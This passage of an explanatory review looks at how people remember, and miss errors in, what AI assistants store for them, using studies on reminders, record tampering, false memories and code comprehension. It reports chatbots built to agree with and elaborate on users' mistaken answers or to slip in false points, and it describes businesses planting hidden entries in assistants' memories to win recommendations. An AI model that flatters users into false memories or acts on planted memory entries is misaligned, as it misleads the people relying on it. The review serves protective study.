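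This corrects people's behavior on average without giving anyone better insight into their own memory. Someone who already sets too few reminders would probably set even fewer. It would also be a poor fit for medicine doses, because careful users shouldn't become more willing to risk missing one.

### Teaching people how good their memory is

Training is meant to correct both overconfidence and underconfidence. In 2020, Engeler and Gilbert had people predict their scores over nine practice rounds and told them how far off they were. The participants' predictions improved, but their use of reminders did not change.

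The 2026 study tried again with 164 people, and this time paid a bonus to those who scored in the top half. Before each of five practice rounds, the trained group predicted what percentage of the special circles they would get right from memory. Afterwards the computer showed them their prediction and score, and whether they had guessed too high or too low. The others practised without predictions or feedback. The trained group's bias towards reminders averaged 0.81 points, about half the untrained group's 1.60.

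A second experiment divided 416 people into four equal groups to find out which part of the training worked.

| Training | Average bias towards reminders | Average distance from the best offer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 2.42 |
| Predictions only | 0.71 | 2.29 |
| Predictions and scores | 0.38 | 1.86 |
| Predictions, scores and "too high" or "too low" | 1.13 | 1.99 |

The average bias did not fall reliably, and it was higher in the group with the full training than in the untrained group. The distance column leaves out direction, so a person who is 2 points too keen on reminders and one who is 2 points too reluctant don't cancel out. Training helped on this measure. Scores made a clear difference, but predictions alone did not, and telling people the direction of their error added nothing.

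The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers had planned to judge the training by average bias and had not preregistered the distance measure. They also tested people immediately after the training, on the same task they had practised. In daily life, someone who decides in February not to write down a date may not find out until the following January whether they should have, and by then they may misremember how sure they were. In the second experiment, people remembered their earlier confidence as closer to their actual score than it had been.

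A user who writes down a dose from memory before asking the assistant could get around this by dating the guess. It would be better to check the guess against the pharmacy label than against the assistant's record, because if that record were wrong, the user would learn to distrust a correct memory.

### Partial notes about medicines

Richmond, Kearley and colleagues (2023), in *Take a load off*, studied material closer to our user's doses. They cite estimates that patients immediately forget up to 80% of what they hear about their health, and that nearly half of what they do remember is wrong. Patients seldom have time to copy a doctor's words in full, so they write down key terms and rely on these to remember the rest.

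As a baseline, 48 students studied 18 drug interactions, such as "Norvasc + Antivert = bloating", for seven seconds each. In a test afterwards, one of the medicines or the side effect was missing, and the students chose it from a menu. They improved over three rounds and remembered medicines and side effects about equally well.

In two further experiments, people could record either all of the information or only part of it. The second included side effects ranging from mild ones to a heart attack. People did better with partial notes than with memory alone, and better still with full notes.

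A memory summary is also a partial note, since it may reduce an evening's conversation to a line. But the people in these experiments chose what to record, so they could pick the part that would remind them of the rest. When an assistant shortens a conversation about two medicines to "takes medication for blood pressure", the user did not choose those words and may not recall either name from them. The experiments also measured whether people could fill a gap in a correct record, not whether they could catch an error such as a wrong dose. People may get less practice at catching errors if their record is full and they never have to complete it from memory.

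### What is left when the reminder goes

People tend to hand over what matters most. In *Value-based routing of delayed intentions into brain-based versus external memory stores*, Dupont, Zhu and Gilbert (2023) used a version of the circle task in which some circles were worth ten times as much money as others. The University of Copenhagen's *Surprising news* (2022) reports that 158 volunteers did the task 16 times, with reminders available half the time. They mostly set reminders for the high-value circles, and their memory for these improved by 18%. Their memory for the low-value circles improved by 27%, even when they had set no reminders for them.

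Dupont and colleagues call this a spillover. Reminders let people use their limited memory for the low-value circles, when they would otherwise have used it for the high-value ones. The gain for low-value circles appeared again in a second experiment in which people offloaded only the high-value ones.

In a third experiment, the researchers took the reminders away, and people then remembered the low-value circles better than the high-value ones. Similarly, a user who relied on an assistant to store their medication doses could, if its notes were lost, remember their favorite restaurants better than their doses. Dinh reports in *To-Do Lists Free Up Memory For Other Tasks, Study Finds* that Gilbert advises backing up the most important information. A second note in the same assistant would be a poor backup, since it could disappear with the first.

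The third experiment compared high-value circles with low-value ones, so it doesn't show whether people end up worse off than if they had never had reminders. *Let it go* (Dupre and Ball, 2026) made that comparison with 320 students. The students learned word pairs such as DUNE and MANOR, then did another task, pressing a key whenever DUNE appeared and typing its partner. In the first session, two groups had reminders that always appeared and a third had none. Before the second session, the researchers told one of the reminder groups that reminders were certain and the other that there was a 50% chance of them. Half the students in each of these groups then got no reminders.

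| What students expected in the second session | Correct when no reminder appeared |
|---|---|
| Certain reminders | 15% |
| A 50% chance of reminders | 21% |
| No reminders | 29% |

When the reminders did appear, both groups that had them got about 75% right. The evidence for a loss among students who had expected certain reminders is only modest, because the data were less than three times as likely if the difference was real as if there was none. Students' thoughts while they waited provide much stronger evidence. When the researchers asked, those who expected certain reminders had the word pairs in mind about 15% of the time, compared with about 40% for those who expected none.

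In the first session, by contrast, students with reminders thought about the pairs as often as those without. They stopped only after the reminders had worked. An assistant that gets a user's doses right for several months gives the user a much longer experience of reminders that work, so its first failure may come when the user is least prepared for it.

### When the assistant does the choosing

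These results support leaving important things with an assistant and keeping a separate copy. Reminders help too much to give up for the sake of exercising one's memory. But the assistant has to actually remind the user. The circle beside the edge was in view when people needed it, whereas a lease date in an assistant's memory may stay there unused until the user starts a conversation about housing, so the tenant who wants to give notice in January also needs a calendar alert.

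The results are much weaker evidence about what an assistant stores without being asked. In the experiments, the researchers labelled the valuable circles, and people chose to offload those. An assistant has to guess which remarks matter, and privacy rules may discourage it from storing the important ones. With its default settings, Claude could store a user's taste in restaurants but leave out their medication doses.

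People also knew which circles they had moved, so they knew which ones they still had to remember. A user who doesn't know that the software has stored a dose doesn't get the relief that produced the spillover. A user who wrongly assumes it has may turn their attention to less important things, as the volunteers did, but with no reminder to make up for it.

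## Altered and lost records

In the reminder experiments, people got either a correct reminder or none. A stored record can also be wrong. An assistant might give a user the wrong dose because an outsider altered the record (tampering), because the software recorded the dose incorrectly (honest error), or because the doctor has since halved the dose (staleness). The record might also disappear (loss). Psychologists have studied tampering most closely, since a researcher can change a file while its owner is busy with something else.

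### One extra word

In *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation* (Risko, Kelly and colleagues, 2019), 72 students listened to lists of about 20 unrelated words and typed each word into a file. The researcher then switched off the screen, and the students counted backwards in sevens for 30 seconds. When the screen came back on, they wrote out the list on paper with the file in view. Beside each word, they rated from 0% to 100% how confident they were that they had heard it.

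The students got their first three lists back exactly as they had typed them. While they were counting after the fourth list, the researcher added a word to the file, at the top for half the students and in the middle for the rest. All 72 students copied out the added word.

Copying a word doesn't prove that someone believes in it, and 19 students wrote it down with a confidence of 0%. They may have thought their task was to copy whatever the file contained. The other measures are therefore more informative.

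| | Word added at the top | Word added in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence that they had heard it | 46% | 79% |
| Accepted it, taking 50% confidence as the dividing line | 47% | 86% |
| Reported nothing odd when asked about the last list | 56% | 86% |
| Picked it out when told that a word might have been added | 53% | 28% |

Average confidence in the real words on that list was 89%. By guessing, students would have picked out the added word about 5% of the time, so they had some sense of which word was wrong, but most of those with the added word in the middle chose a real one instead. By the strictest measure, 19% of the students with the added word at the top and 33% of those with it in the middle did not notice it. They were completely certain they had heard it, did not mention it in answer to three increasingly pointed questions, and failed to pick it out at the end.

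The top of the list may not be much safer than the middle. Students were also less sure of real words at the top, and a later experiment found little difference between the top and the middle.

### From the file into memory

Risko and colleagues then tested whether people would still remember the added word after the file was gone. In a second experiment, 40 students went through the same procedure, with the word always added in the middle. They were warier this time, with an average confidence of 50%. After another 30 seconds of counting, they took a surprise test without the file, judging whether each word in a long series had been on the last list.

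A third experiment, with 120 students, changed the first test as well. Students looked at one word at a time, with the file available, and rated whether they had heard it, instead of copying out the list. This removed the temptation to copy everything, yet 77% accepted the added word when it was at the top and 78% when it was in the middle. They then took the same surprise test without the file.

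| Share accepted as part of the last list, without the file | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Words that were on the last list | 66% | 70% |
| The added word | 60% | 45–50% |
| Words from the list before | 40% | 35% |
| Words from no list | 2.5% | 4% |

In the second experiment, students accepted the added word about as often as the real ones. In the third, they could partly tell it from the real ones, but nearly half still accepted it. The difference from the previous list is less certain, because in both experiments it was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

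In these false memories, the students were mistaken about where the added word came from. They had seen it in their file a minute earlier but thought they had heard it with the others. A user could make the same mistake about a medicine. After reading a wrong dose in an assistant's answer, they might later remember the figure and believe that it came from the doctor. The error would then be in both the record and their memory, so comparing the two would seem to confirm it.

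In the third experiment, 54% of the students who had accepted the word as real with the file in view did so again without the file, compared with 26% of those who had rejected it. Doubting the word at the time seems to have given some protection, though the students who doubted it may simply have had better memories.

### Why the change stays hidden

Risko and colleagues point to three causes that reinforce each other. The first is weak encoding. People who expect to have a file put less effort into remembering its contents, so they have little to compare the file with afterwards.

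The second is that people expect to forget what they have saved, so they can put an unfamiliar entry down to forgetting rather than treat it as a warning. The third is that people trust files, because computers normally return them unchanged. In these experiments, the file had also been right three times in a row. A student who didn't remember a word could therefore conclude that they had forgotten it, since that was more plausible than somebody changing the file.

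The students registered the change to some extent. Those who accepted the added word in the middle of the list took about 1.6 seconds, while others took 1.1 seconds to accept a real word in the same place. The researchers had planned this analysis only as exploratory, but it suggests that people briefly doubted the added word and accepted it anyway. If people use such feelings to decide whether to endorse what a store returns, the excuse and the trust are harmful because they give people grounds to ignore those feelings.

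Risko and colleagues think the experiments understate the problem, because typing a word helps people remember it and less than a minute passed before the test. An assistant's user may have told it a fact months before consulting it. On the other hand, the students lost nothing by accepting a wrong word, and one random word fits easily into a list of random words. The researchers expect people to notice "apple" more often in a list of words about sleep. A medicine the user has never taken might stand out in the same way, but a wrong dose of a familiar medicine would not.

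Users have even more excuse for missing an altered entry in an assistant's memory. Otto wrote his notebook himself, and the students typed their own lists, so both had some idea of how an entry should look. Memory synthesis rewords the user's remarks, so unfamiliar wording is normal and isn't a sign that an entry has been altered.

### Warnings and expectations

If trust and weak encoding hide the change, reducing either should help people notice it. Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2021) tested both in *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation*. In their first experiment, 94% of 32 students accepted a word that the researcher had added to their fourth list. When the researcher then told them which word it was and asked if they had noticed, only 19% said they had. The researcher added another word to the fifth list, and 72% accepted it.

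The second experiment, with 160 people online, was more demanding. Participants had to type only the words they believed had been on the list. Half of them learned about the tampering after the fourth list.

| Share who included the word | Fourth list | Fifth list |
|---|---|---|
| Added word, people told of the tampering | 78% | 41% |
| Added word, people not told | 65% | 58% |
| Real word, people told of the tampering | 93% | 90% |

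The warning made people more discerning without making them distrust the whole list, since they went on including the real word. The two groups differed somewhat on the fourth list, before anyone was warned, but that could have been chance. The warned group also said they had relied on the saved list as much as the others did. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, a study of warnings about AI, likewise treats general trust in AI as separate from reliance on a particular false claim.

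This warning was far stronger than the ones assistants give. Participants learned that someone had just changed their own list and which word was false, yet 41% still accepted the next false word. A standing notice that an assistant can make mistakes gives users no such example, so it would probably be less effective.

In the third experiment, another 160 participants completed three lists with the saved copy available. Before the fourth list, the researchers told half of them that they would not have the copy this time. Everyone then got it anyway, with a word added. Of those who had expected to do without the copy, 44% accepted the added word, compared with 66% of the others. When asked to pick out the false word, 75% of those who had expected no copy chose correctly, compared with 54% of the others.

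The likely reason is that people who expected no copy tried harder to learn the words. Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that the unexpected return of the list may instead have made them suspicious. If effort is the explanation, learning a few facts as if the phone will be dead helps a user notice a false record as well as manage without one.

Some people caught the added word by being strict about every word. In the second experiment, people who left it out on the fourth list had included 80% of the real words on the first three lists, compared with 93% for people who missed the change. Being this strict makes sense for medication doses, where a false alarm only means checking the pharmacy label, but it would be tiresome for restaurant preferences.

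### Chatbots that mislead

A file can contain errors, but a chatbot can also agree with a user's mistake and elaborate on it. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery. Most of them then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which were misleading. One asked about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot.

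One group answered questions on an online form. A second answered the same questions from a scripted chatbot. A third talked to a chatbot built on a language model, which the researchers had instructed to agree with each answer and reinforce it. If someone answered yes to the question about the camera, this chatbot told them they were correct, added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle, and praised their attention to detail. A control group went straight to the memory test.

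| Average number of false memories, out of five | Straight afterwards | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Online form | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 1.82 | 1.84 |

The widely repeated figure of 36.4% comes from the last group's 1.82 out of five, and is a share of the misleading items, not of the people. Results for the scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from those for the form, so talking to a machine was not the main problem. The third chatbot's replies caused the further rise.

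After a week, the gap between the people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot and the control group had shrunk from 1.28 false memories to 0.82, because the control group had developed more false memories on its own. The chatbot group was still more confident in its false memories than the control group was, but no more confident in its true ones.

The researchers told the chatbot to behave this way and presented it as belonging to the police, so the figures don't show how often an ordinary assistant would do the same. But assistants tend to agree with users even without such instructions, and one with memory can also draw on details from the user's life. Chan and colleagues cite a joint analysis of eight earlier studies in which researchers tried to give people memories of events that had never happened. About 30% of participants formed one. The rate rose to 46% when the suggestion included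 details from the person's own life, they were asked to imagine the event, and there was no photograph of it.

Discussing an article with an AI may also do more harm than reading the AI's summary of it. For *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had 180 people read an article about Thai elections, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. Some then read an AI's summary of the article, and others discussed it with a chatbot. In each case the AI was honest with half the people and slipped in false points for the rest. A fifth group neither read a summary nor used the chatbot.

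People who had talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories and remembered the fewest true points. According to the paper's abstract, the misleading summary also increased false memories, but Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that this increase was small enough to be due to chance. Each group had only 36 people, who took the test immediately, on a subject that meant little to them.

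If the difference is real, a wrong line on a memory summary page may be less harmful than the same error in a long conversation about a job. In such a conversation, the assistant might remark that the manager sounds controlling, and the user could later remember noticing this at the interview. Risko and colleagues describe related work on "memory blindness", in which witnesses to a crime saw doctored versions of their own earlier statements and their later reports shifted towards the doctored version. A paraphrase in an assistant's record could have the same effect without anyone having doctored it.

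Chatbots can also improve memory. ChatCharlie, a chatbot that asks witnesses for a first account soon after an event, improved their recall in an interview a week later, according to *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*. It asked straightforward questions, and the witnesses supplied the details themselves. An assistant that asked users for their reasons before offering its own would be closer to ChatCharlie than to the police chatbot.

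AI can also alter the photographs people might use to settle what happened. MIT Media Lab summarises an experiment in which 200 people looked at pictures and later saw either the same pictures or versions that AI had changed. Those who saw AI-generated videos made from edited pictures had about twice as many false memories as those who saw the originals again. A photograph of a pharmacy label is a good backup as long as no enhancement software has altered it.

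### Planted entries in real assistants

Outsiders have already tried to tamper with assistants' memories, as the researchers did with the students' files. Microsoft (2026) used an invented website to show that an outsider can add an entry to an assistant's memory without the user's knowledge. The stored memories then listed the site as a trusted source.

Over 60 days, the company's security researchers found about 50 different attempts to plant such entries, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. All came from real businesses, not criminals, that wanted assistants to recommend them. Several concerned health or financial advice, and one came from a company that sells security products.

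These are counts of attempts, and Microsoft does not report how many entries reached anyone's memory or changed an answer. It says success varied between assistants and over time. After adding protections to its own assistant, Copilot, it could no longer reproduce some of the earlier cases there. Microsoft sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in the threat. Still, its researchers looked only at links in email traffic, so they would have missed attempts made elsewhere.

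A recommendation planted in an assistant's memory is harder to catch than a planted medication dose, because the user can check a dose against the label but has nowhere to look up whether a preference for one supplier is right. In an example invented by Microsoft, a finance director asks an assistant to compare suppliers and signs a contract worth millions with the one it recommends. The director has forgotten the moment, weeks earlier, when the entry favoring that supplier was planted in the assistant's memory.

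Microsoft advises users to look through their stored memories and delete any that they don't remember creating. That worked well enough when users dictated most entries. Now that the software writes most of them, users won't remember creating the genuine entries either, so not remembering an entry doesn't show that it was planted. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. Users can check the references elsewhere, but the assistant may still be drawing on the planted entry when it explains the recommendation.

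A history of changes, such as Gemini's, would help more if it also showed where each entry came from. For example, a user who doesn't remember whether they ever praised a supplier could then see that the entry was made on an afternoon when they were only reading an article.

### Mistakes with nobody behind them

Memory software also makes mistakes without any interference. *MemTrace* (2026) traces the errors of several memory systems to their causes. In one of them, Mem0, an update could keep a note's topic but silently overwrite important details, such as a number or a date. Mem0 also merged similar events that it should have kept separate. If our user's doctor changed one medicine at one appointment and a different medicine at another, the system could record only one appointment and one change. The tracing is automated and makes some mistakes.

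Other errors concern who said what. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes a test case in which an assistant suggested choosing audiobooks read by their authors over ones read by celebrities. The user never took up the suggestion, but it was recorded as the user's choice. In another case, an assistant proposed sending market reports to clients without asking for approval each time, and the user replied with a question about a basketball game. The assistant later acted wrongly even though it still had access to the full conversation. The paper uses these cases to illustrate types of error, so they do not show how common such errors are. They show that a record can present an assistant's remark about a controlling manager as the user's own view.

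Designers can make altered and lost records less likely. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a survey of companion and assistant software, describes a system called GAIA that accepts only the user's own statements as evidence about the user, so it can't store the assistant's guesses as facts. GAIA and another system, pulse, also keep old facts alongside the new ones that replaced them, so a bad update doesn't destroy the correct entry.

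Users catch some of these errors easily. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), people who use AI companions described correcting them. One had to tell the AI that a romantic episode in a fictional character's past "does not exist". Another objected when the AI concluded, from how often they confided in it, that they wanted a listener and not advice. Neither had to look anything up, because one knew the character well and the other knew their own wishes. Most people would have to look up a detail such as the end date of a lease.

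### When the facts move on

Unlike a planted or mistaken entry, a stale one matches the original conversation, because it was right when the software stored it. If a user types a dose in February and the doctor halves it in June, checking the February chat will confirm the outdated dose.

*MemShift* (2026) divides keeping a record current into detection (noticing that something has changed) and repair (working out the new value). Its example is an assistant that has stored a list of someone's important contacts. If the person later changes what they mean by "important", the list is out of date even though nobody has edited it. One memory system may miss the change and another may notice it but produce the wrong list, yet both can get about the same test score. The paper finds that better detection helps only as far as the system can also make the repair.

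Users can also separate detecting a fault from repairing it. Remembering that the dose changed is enough to detect the fault, and the pharmacy label gives the correct dose. A small amount of unaided recall helps most with this fault because the software can't detect such a change by itself.

Outdated memories are also a common complaint. Participants in *Before Bringing It Up* described an AI that brought up a cold from weeks earlier, and another that went back to treating a character as a poor student after the story had moved on two years and the character's grades had improved. One participant thought an AI should remember a passing mood for a week at most. An expiry date would suit moods and colds, but it would work less well for the dose of a long-term medicine, which can stay the same for years and then change overnight. A visible date on each entry would be more useful for doses, since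 it would show the user how long ago the record was last confirmed.

### Two years of work

The best-known case of loss followed a change the user made to his own settings, not an attack or a faulty entry. Marcel Bucher, a professor of plant sciences at the University of Cologne, described it in *Nature* in January 2026. According to unwire.hk (2026), a Hong Kong technology site, he used ChatGPT every day for emails, course outlines, grant applications, lectures and exams. In August 2025 he switched off the setting that let OpenAI use his data to improve its models, to see whether everything would still work. His project folders vanished and his chats were permanently deleted. He had copies of some of the material, but he lost much of two years' work.

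Bucher said he had received no warning. OpenAI disputed this and said ChatGPT asks users for confirmation before they permanently delete a chat. It added that deleted chats can't be recovered and that people should keep their own backups of professional work. The published accounts don't establish whether Bucher received a warning.

Reactions were divided. Gizmodo's *Professor Reports That OpenAI Deleted His Work, World Laughs in His Face* describes the mockery on social media, much of it aimed at Bucher for using AI at all. Krammer (2026), in *Your bot of choice is not a filing cabinet*, was more sympathetic but thought the lesson for academics was about how they manage their data. That advice is sound, but Bucher's reliance on ChatGPT is understandable, because it had kept his work available for two years and the setting he changed concerned model training, not storage. In the terms of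 transactive memory, he had a good directory of what the assistant held but misunderstood what could delete it.

Bucher lost conversations and drafts, which contain more than the short notes in an assistant's memory. He noticed the loss at once, but a single dose could disappear from a record without any sign.

Some software makes deletion reversible for a time. Leon, another of the systems in *A Life of Its Own*, marks a record as deleted and removes it permanently only after a set period. ChatGPT also takes up to 30 days to erase a deleted chat, according to unwire.hk, but users can't recover the chat during that time.

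### Which checks catch which faults

A user has only a few ways to check a record, and most miss some kinds of fault. The table shows how they apply to a fact such as a medication dose.

| Check | Planted entry | Honest error | Stale entry | Lost entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the assistant again | No | No | No | No |
| Read through the stored record | If it looks odd | If it looks odd | If it has a date | If the user knows what should be there |
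| Find the original chat | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if the chat survives |
| Look at the current pharmacy label | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The label is the most reliable record because someone else keeps it up to date and the assistant can't change it. A signed lease is nearly as reliable, as long as the tenant has not renewed it. No comparable record exists for the reasons for refusing a job, since even the user's own dated notes can't show whether the user still feels the same way.

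People in the experiments rarely had a reason to make these checks, because most of those who accepted the added word felt sure of it. A user who looks at the label only when an answer seems wrong will therefore miss many of the errors that matter. It would be safer to check at particular events, such as a new prescription or the first cold remedy of the winter, even if the answer looks convincing.

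## Experiments with people who use AI assistants

The students who didn't notice an added word had typed their lists into an ordinary file, not an AI assistant. To find out whether people forget what they leave with an AI assistant, researchers could give one group an assistant with persistent memory and another the same assistant without it, then test both groups months later on their medicine doses, lease dates and reasons for past decisions. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Most experiments with AI assistants take an hour or two and test what people remember or can do after an AI has supplied an answer, an essay or some code.

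Most of these experiments also measure how well people perform without help. Very few include a deliberate error to test whether people notice it.

### Switching memory on and off

*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) includes a pilot that switched an assistant's memory on and off for the same people, who brought requests from their own lives. Every five conversations, the assistant gained or lost access to summaries of earlier ones. Participants knew that its access would vary but not when. For every participant, the assistant could infer more new personal details while its memory was on. The pilot did not measure what participants themselves remembered, but the same design would suit a test of recall. *What should AI forget?* (2026) compared two ways of controlling what an assistant keeps, and participants reported how usable, understandable and trustworthy they found each one.

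*MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people know what an AI has stored. The study had 132 people build two rental apps, one for apartments and one for cars, with a coding agent, an AI that writes and edits software. In one group, the agent updated its memory automatically and people could read a summary of it. In another, the person and the agent could both edit a shared plain text file. The third group used MemoSync, a system in which the agent proposes entries for the user to approve, shows which ones it plans to use at each step, and reports afterwards whether it followed them.

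After each session, a questionnaire listed every stored entry. People rated how well each entry matched what they had wanted stored, and how completely they thought the agent remembered it.

| | Automatic memory | Shared file | MemoSync |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries matched what the user wanted | 78% | 66% | 88% |
| User was right about what the agent remembered | 87% | 76% | 94% |
| Average number of times the user inspected the memory | 7.3 | 8.7 | 70.3 |
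| Score on the programming tasks | 48% | 51% | 60% |

People with the shared file could read all of it, yet they knew the least about what was in the agent's memory. Of the 12 developers Zhang and colleagues interviewed beforehand, 11 rarely read such files in full once the files had grown. MemoSync showed people the memory entries when the agent was about to use them. People using MemoSync inspected the agent's memory at least eight times as often as the other groups, without reporting more effort or taking detectably longer.

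The second row of the table is weak evidence of oversight, though, because every entry in the questionnaire was in the agent's memory. The right answer was always that the agent remembered the entry completely, so someone who trusted the agent about everything would have scored 100%. Including a false entry, like the word that Risko and colleagues added to their students' lists, would have tested whether users could spot one. Users' judgements of whether the agent had applied an entry are better evidence, because users erred in both directions. On a five-point scale, MemoSync users were off by an average of 0.19 points, compared with 0.42 for automatic memory and 0.38 for the shared file.

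Nine developers then used MemoSync on their own projects for a week. One left the agent working while he or she wrote a paper, and returned to find that the software had flagged a requirement the agent had ignored. Another saw the agent cite the wrong entry and stopped it immediately, which was possible because the citation was visible while there was still time to act. A date on a stored dose would similarly be most useful beside the advice that relies on it. The developers also wanted fewer requests for confirmation. A user who has to approve every restaurant preference may well have stopped reading the requests by the time one concerns a dose.

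### Assistants built as memory aids

Some researchers are building assistants mainly to help people remember. *AR Secretary Agent* (2025) describes glasses that recognise a person's face and show the wearer a short summary of what that person said before. In the experiment, participants met four speakers. Three or four days later, without warning, the researchers asked them for the names of two of the speakers and the content of their speeches. Participants then received the glasses' one- or two-sentence summaries and added anything else they remembered. Their score was the share of important keywords they produced.

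This procedure separates what people recall alone from what a summary helps them recall, and personal assistants should be tested in a similar way. It also compares people who had tried to remember the speeches with people who had not. But counting extra keywords can't show whether a wearer would notice that a summary credited a remark to the wrong speaker.

*REMORA* (2026) describes a voice assistant for people who have trouble remembering. Ten of them tried it in staged situations, where the assistant captured a short conversation and the person later asked it for a detail, such as an appointment, a name or where an object was. One question was about something the assistant had never captured. That question is valuable because a person with a poor memory may struggle to recognise an invented answer, so the only safe reply is that there is no record. The sample is too small to support more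 than a description, and the pilot tested recall with the assistant's help, not what users could remember alone.

### Quoting one's own essay

The best-known experiment on AI and memory comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays in three sessions. A third used ChatGPT, a third a search engine and a third no tools. The researchers recorded participants' brain activity as they wrote and interviewed them afterwards.

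According to PPC Land's *Study reveals concerning cognitive effects of using ChatGPT for essay writing*, 83% of the ChatGPT group (15 of 18 people) could not accurately quote from an essay they had written minutes earlier, compared with 11% (two of 18) in each of the other groups. By the third session, only six of the ChatGPT group still failed. Interviews followed every session, so people may have come to expect the question and paid more attention to their sentences. Expecting a test also helped students in the pattern-copying experiments.

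In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) question how much the original study's result shows. They calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 people. It is unclear how the original researchers matched people's quotations to their essays, and ChatGPT's sentences may have been harder to repeat because they were more complex. The original researchers also asked people about their arguments, which would have been a better test of understanding, but did not report the answers. People who used a search engine quoted their essays as well as those who used no tools, which counts against the idea that any outside help weakens memory.

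A fourth session, in which 18 of the participants swapped between ChatGPT and no tools, is even harder to interpret. Stanković and colleagues found that the paper's results section and discussion contradict each other on which group quoted better. The brain recordings are also ambiguous, because weaker connectivity might reflect lower motivation or shifting attention. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reports similar warnings from other scientists, and the researchers' website, also called *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, describes the findings as preliminary and specific to essays written in an educational setting.

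The large gap in the first session is still hard to attribute to chance. One simple explanation is that people remember their own sentences better than those they accepted from an assistant. If so, a user who asks an assistant to write up their reasons for refusing a job may not remember the write-up a year later, though they could still remember the reasons.

People who can't quote a text may still be able to spot a change in it, but nobody tested this by altering the essays. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) uses a fuller procedure. People do 50 easy sums, reproduce as much of their own writing as they can with the topics as cues, and then take a sentence recognition test. The recognition test is closer to what a user has to do when an assistant presents a line as something they once said.

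People may also forget which parts of their work involved AI. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) describes an experiment in which people solved problems with or without AI. They later saw the solutions again and said whether each idea, and the wording of each solution, was their own or came with AI support. They often got this wrong, especially when they had done part of the work themselves and part with the AI. A long conversation about a job offer, including the remark about a controlling manager, is this kind of mixed work.

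### Finding errors in one's own program

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested whether people catch errors in something they made with AI. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short program by hand and another with a chatbot, and read the description of a third without writing it. The tasks were small, such as converting percentages to grades or totalling an invoice.

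The researchers then planted four errors in each of the participant's programs and five in a ready-made version of the third. They might change a plus to a minus or make a number one too high. Participants had not known this was coming and had to search for the errors without any tools.

| | Written by hand | Written with AI | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
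| Average length of search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Finds that people put down to memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |
| Marked "errors" that were not errors | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

On average, people missed 0.46 of the four errors in the program they had written by hand and 0.8 of the four in the one they had written with AI. The evidence for this difference is modest, because Oertel and colleagues tested the time people took per error found, and the difference in time only just reached the usual threshold for significance (p = .043). The advantage of AI-assisted code over unfamiliar code was much clearer (p < .001). Asking for code, reading it and fitting it into the program evidently left people with some knowledge of it, though less than writing it did.

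People finished programming in about 14 and a half minutes with the AI and 25 without it, and lost only half a minute of that saving in the search. But they did not spend any of the saved time on checking. Screen recordings showed no obvious difference in how they tested the two programs. Ten people, including one who described the routine as "tests pass, zap, done", admitted that they had looked over the AI's code only superficially.

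Participants who kept more of the chatbot's code and pasted more of the task description into their prompts took longer to find each error. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so weaker programmers may simply have relied on it more. Oertel and colleagues also describe a study by Balepur and others of 54 students who built websites. Those who had used a coding agent, which does more of the work by itself, correctly answered fewer questions about their own code than those who had used a chatbot. A similar difference might exist between saved memories that a user dictates and a synthesis that the software writes in the background, but nobody has tested this.

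The planted errors are more like a wrong dose than anything in the essay experiment is, but they differ in two ways. First, the participants knew there were errors to find, while someone reading advice on a cold remedy gets no warning. The percentages therefore measure what people can catch when they look, not how often they look. Second, a program contains clues to its own errors. A reader can work out that an invoice shouldn't subtract the tax, but can't tell from a stored dose that the doctor has since halved it.

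### Learning a programming library

Five people in that experiment thought their programming mistakes had taught them where to search. Shen and Tamkin (2026), researchers at Anthropic, found something similar in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. None had used it before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

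The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz than the group without AI. Anthropic gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without, a slightly wider gap than 4.15 points implies. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. However, everyone in the AI group finished, while four of the 26 people without AI did not.

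The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. This breakdown was exploratory, but people without AI ran into more errors while they worked and had to resolve them alone, which may explain the result. The quiz is therefore more informative about oversight than a test of writing code would be. However, it presented people with faults to diagnose and did not test whether they would notice one while doing other work.

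Some people learned a good deal with AI. The two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86% on the quiz. The seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%, and the four who had it write all the code averaged 39%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so questioning the AI may not have caused the higher scores.

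Even if it did, the lesson would only partly apply to a personal record. Developers can check the AI's explanation by running the code, whereas an assistant's explanation of a stored dose comes from the same record as the dose.

### Showing people how much they hand over

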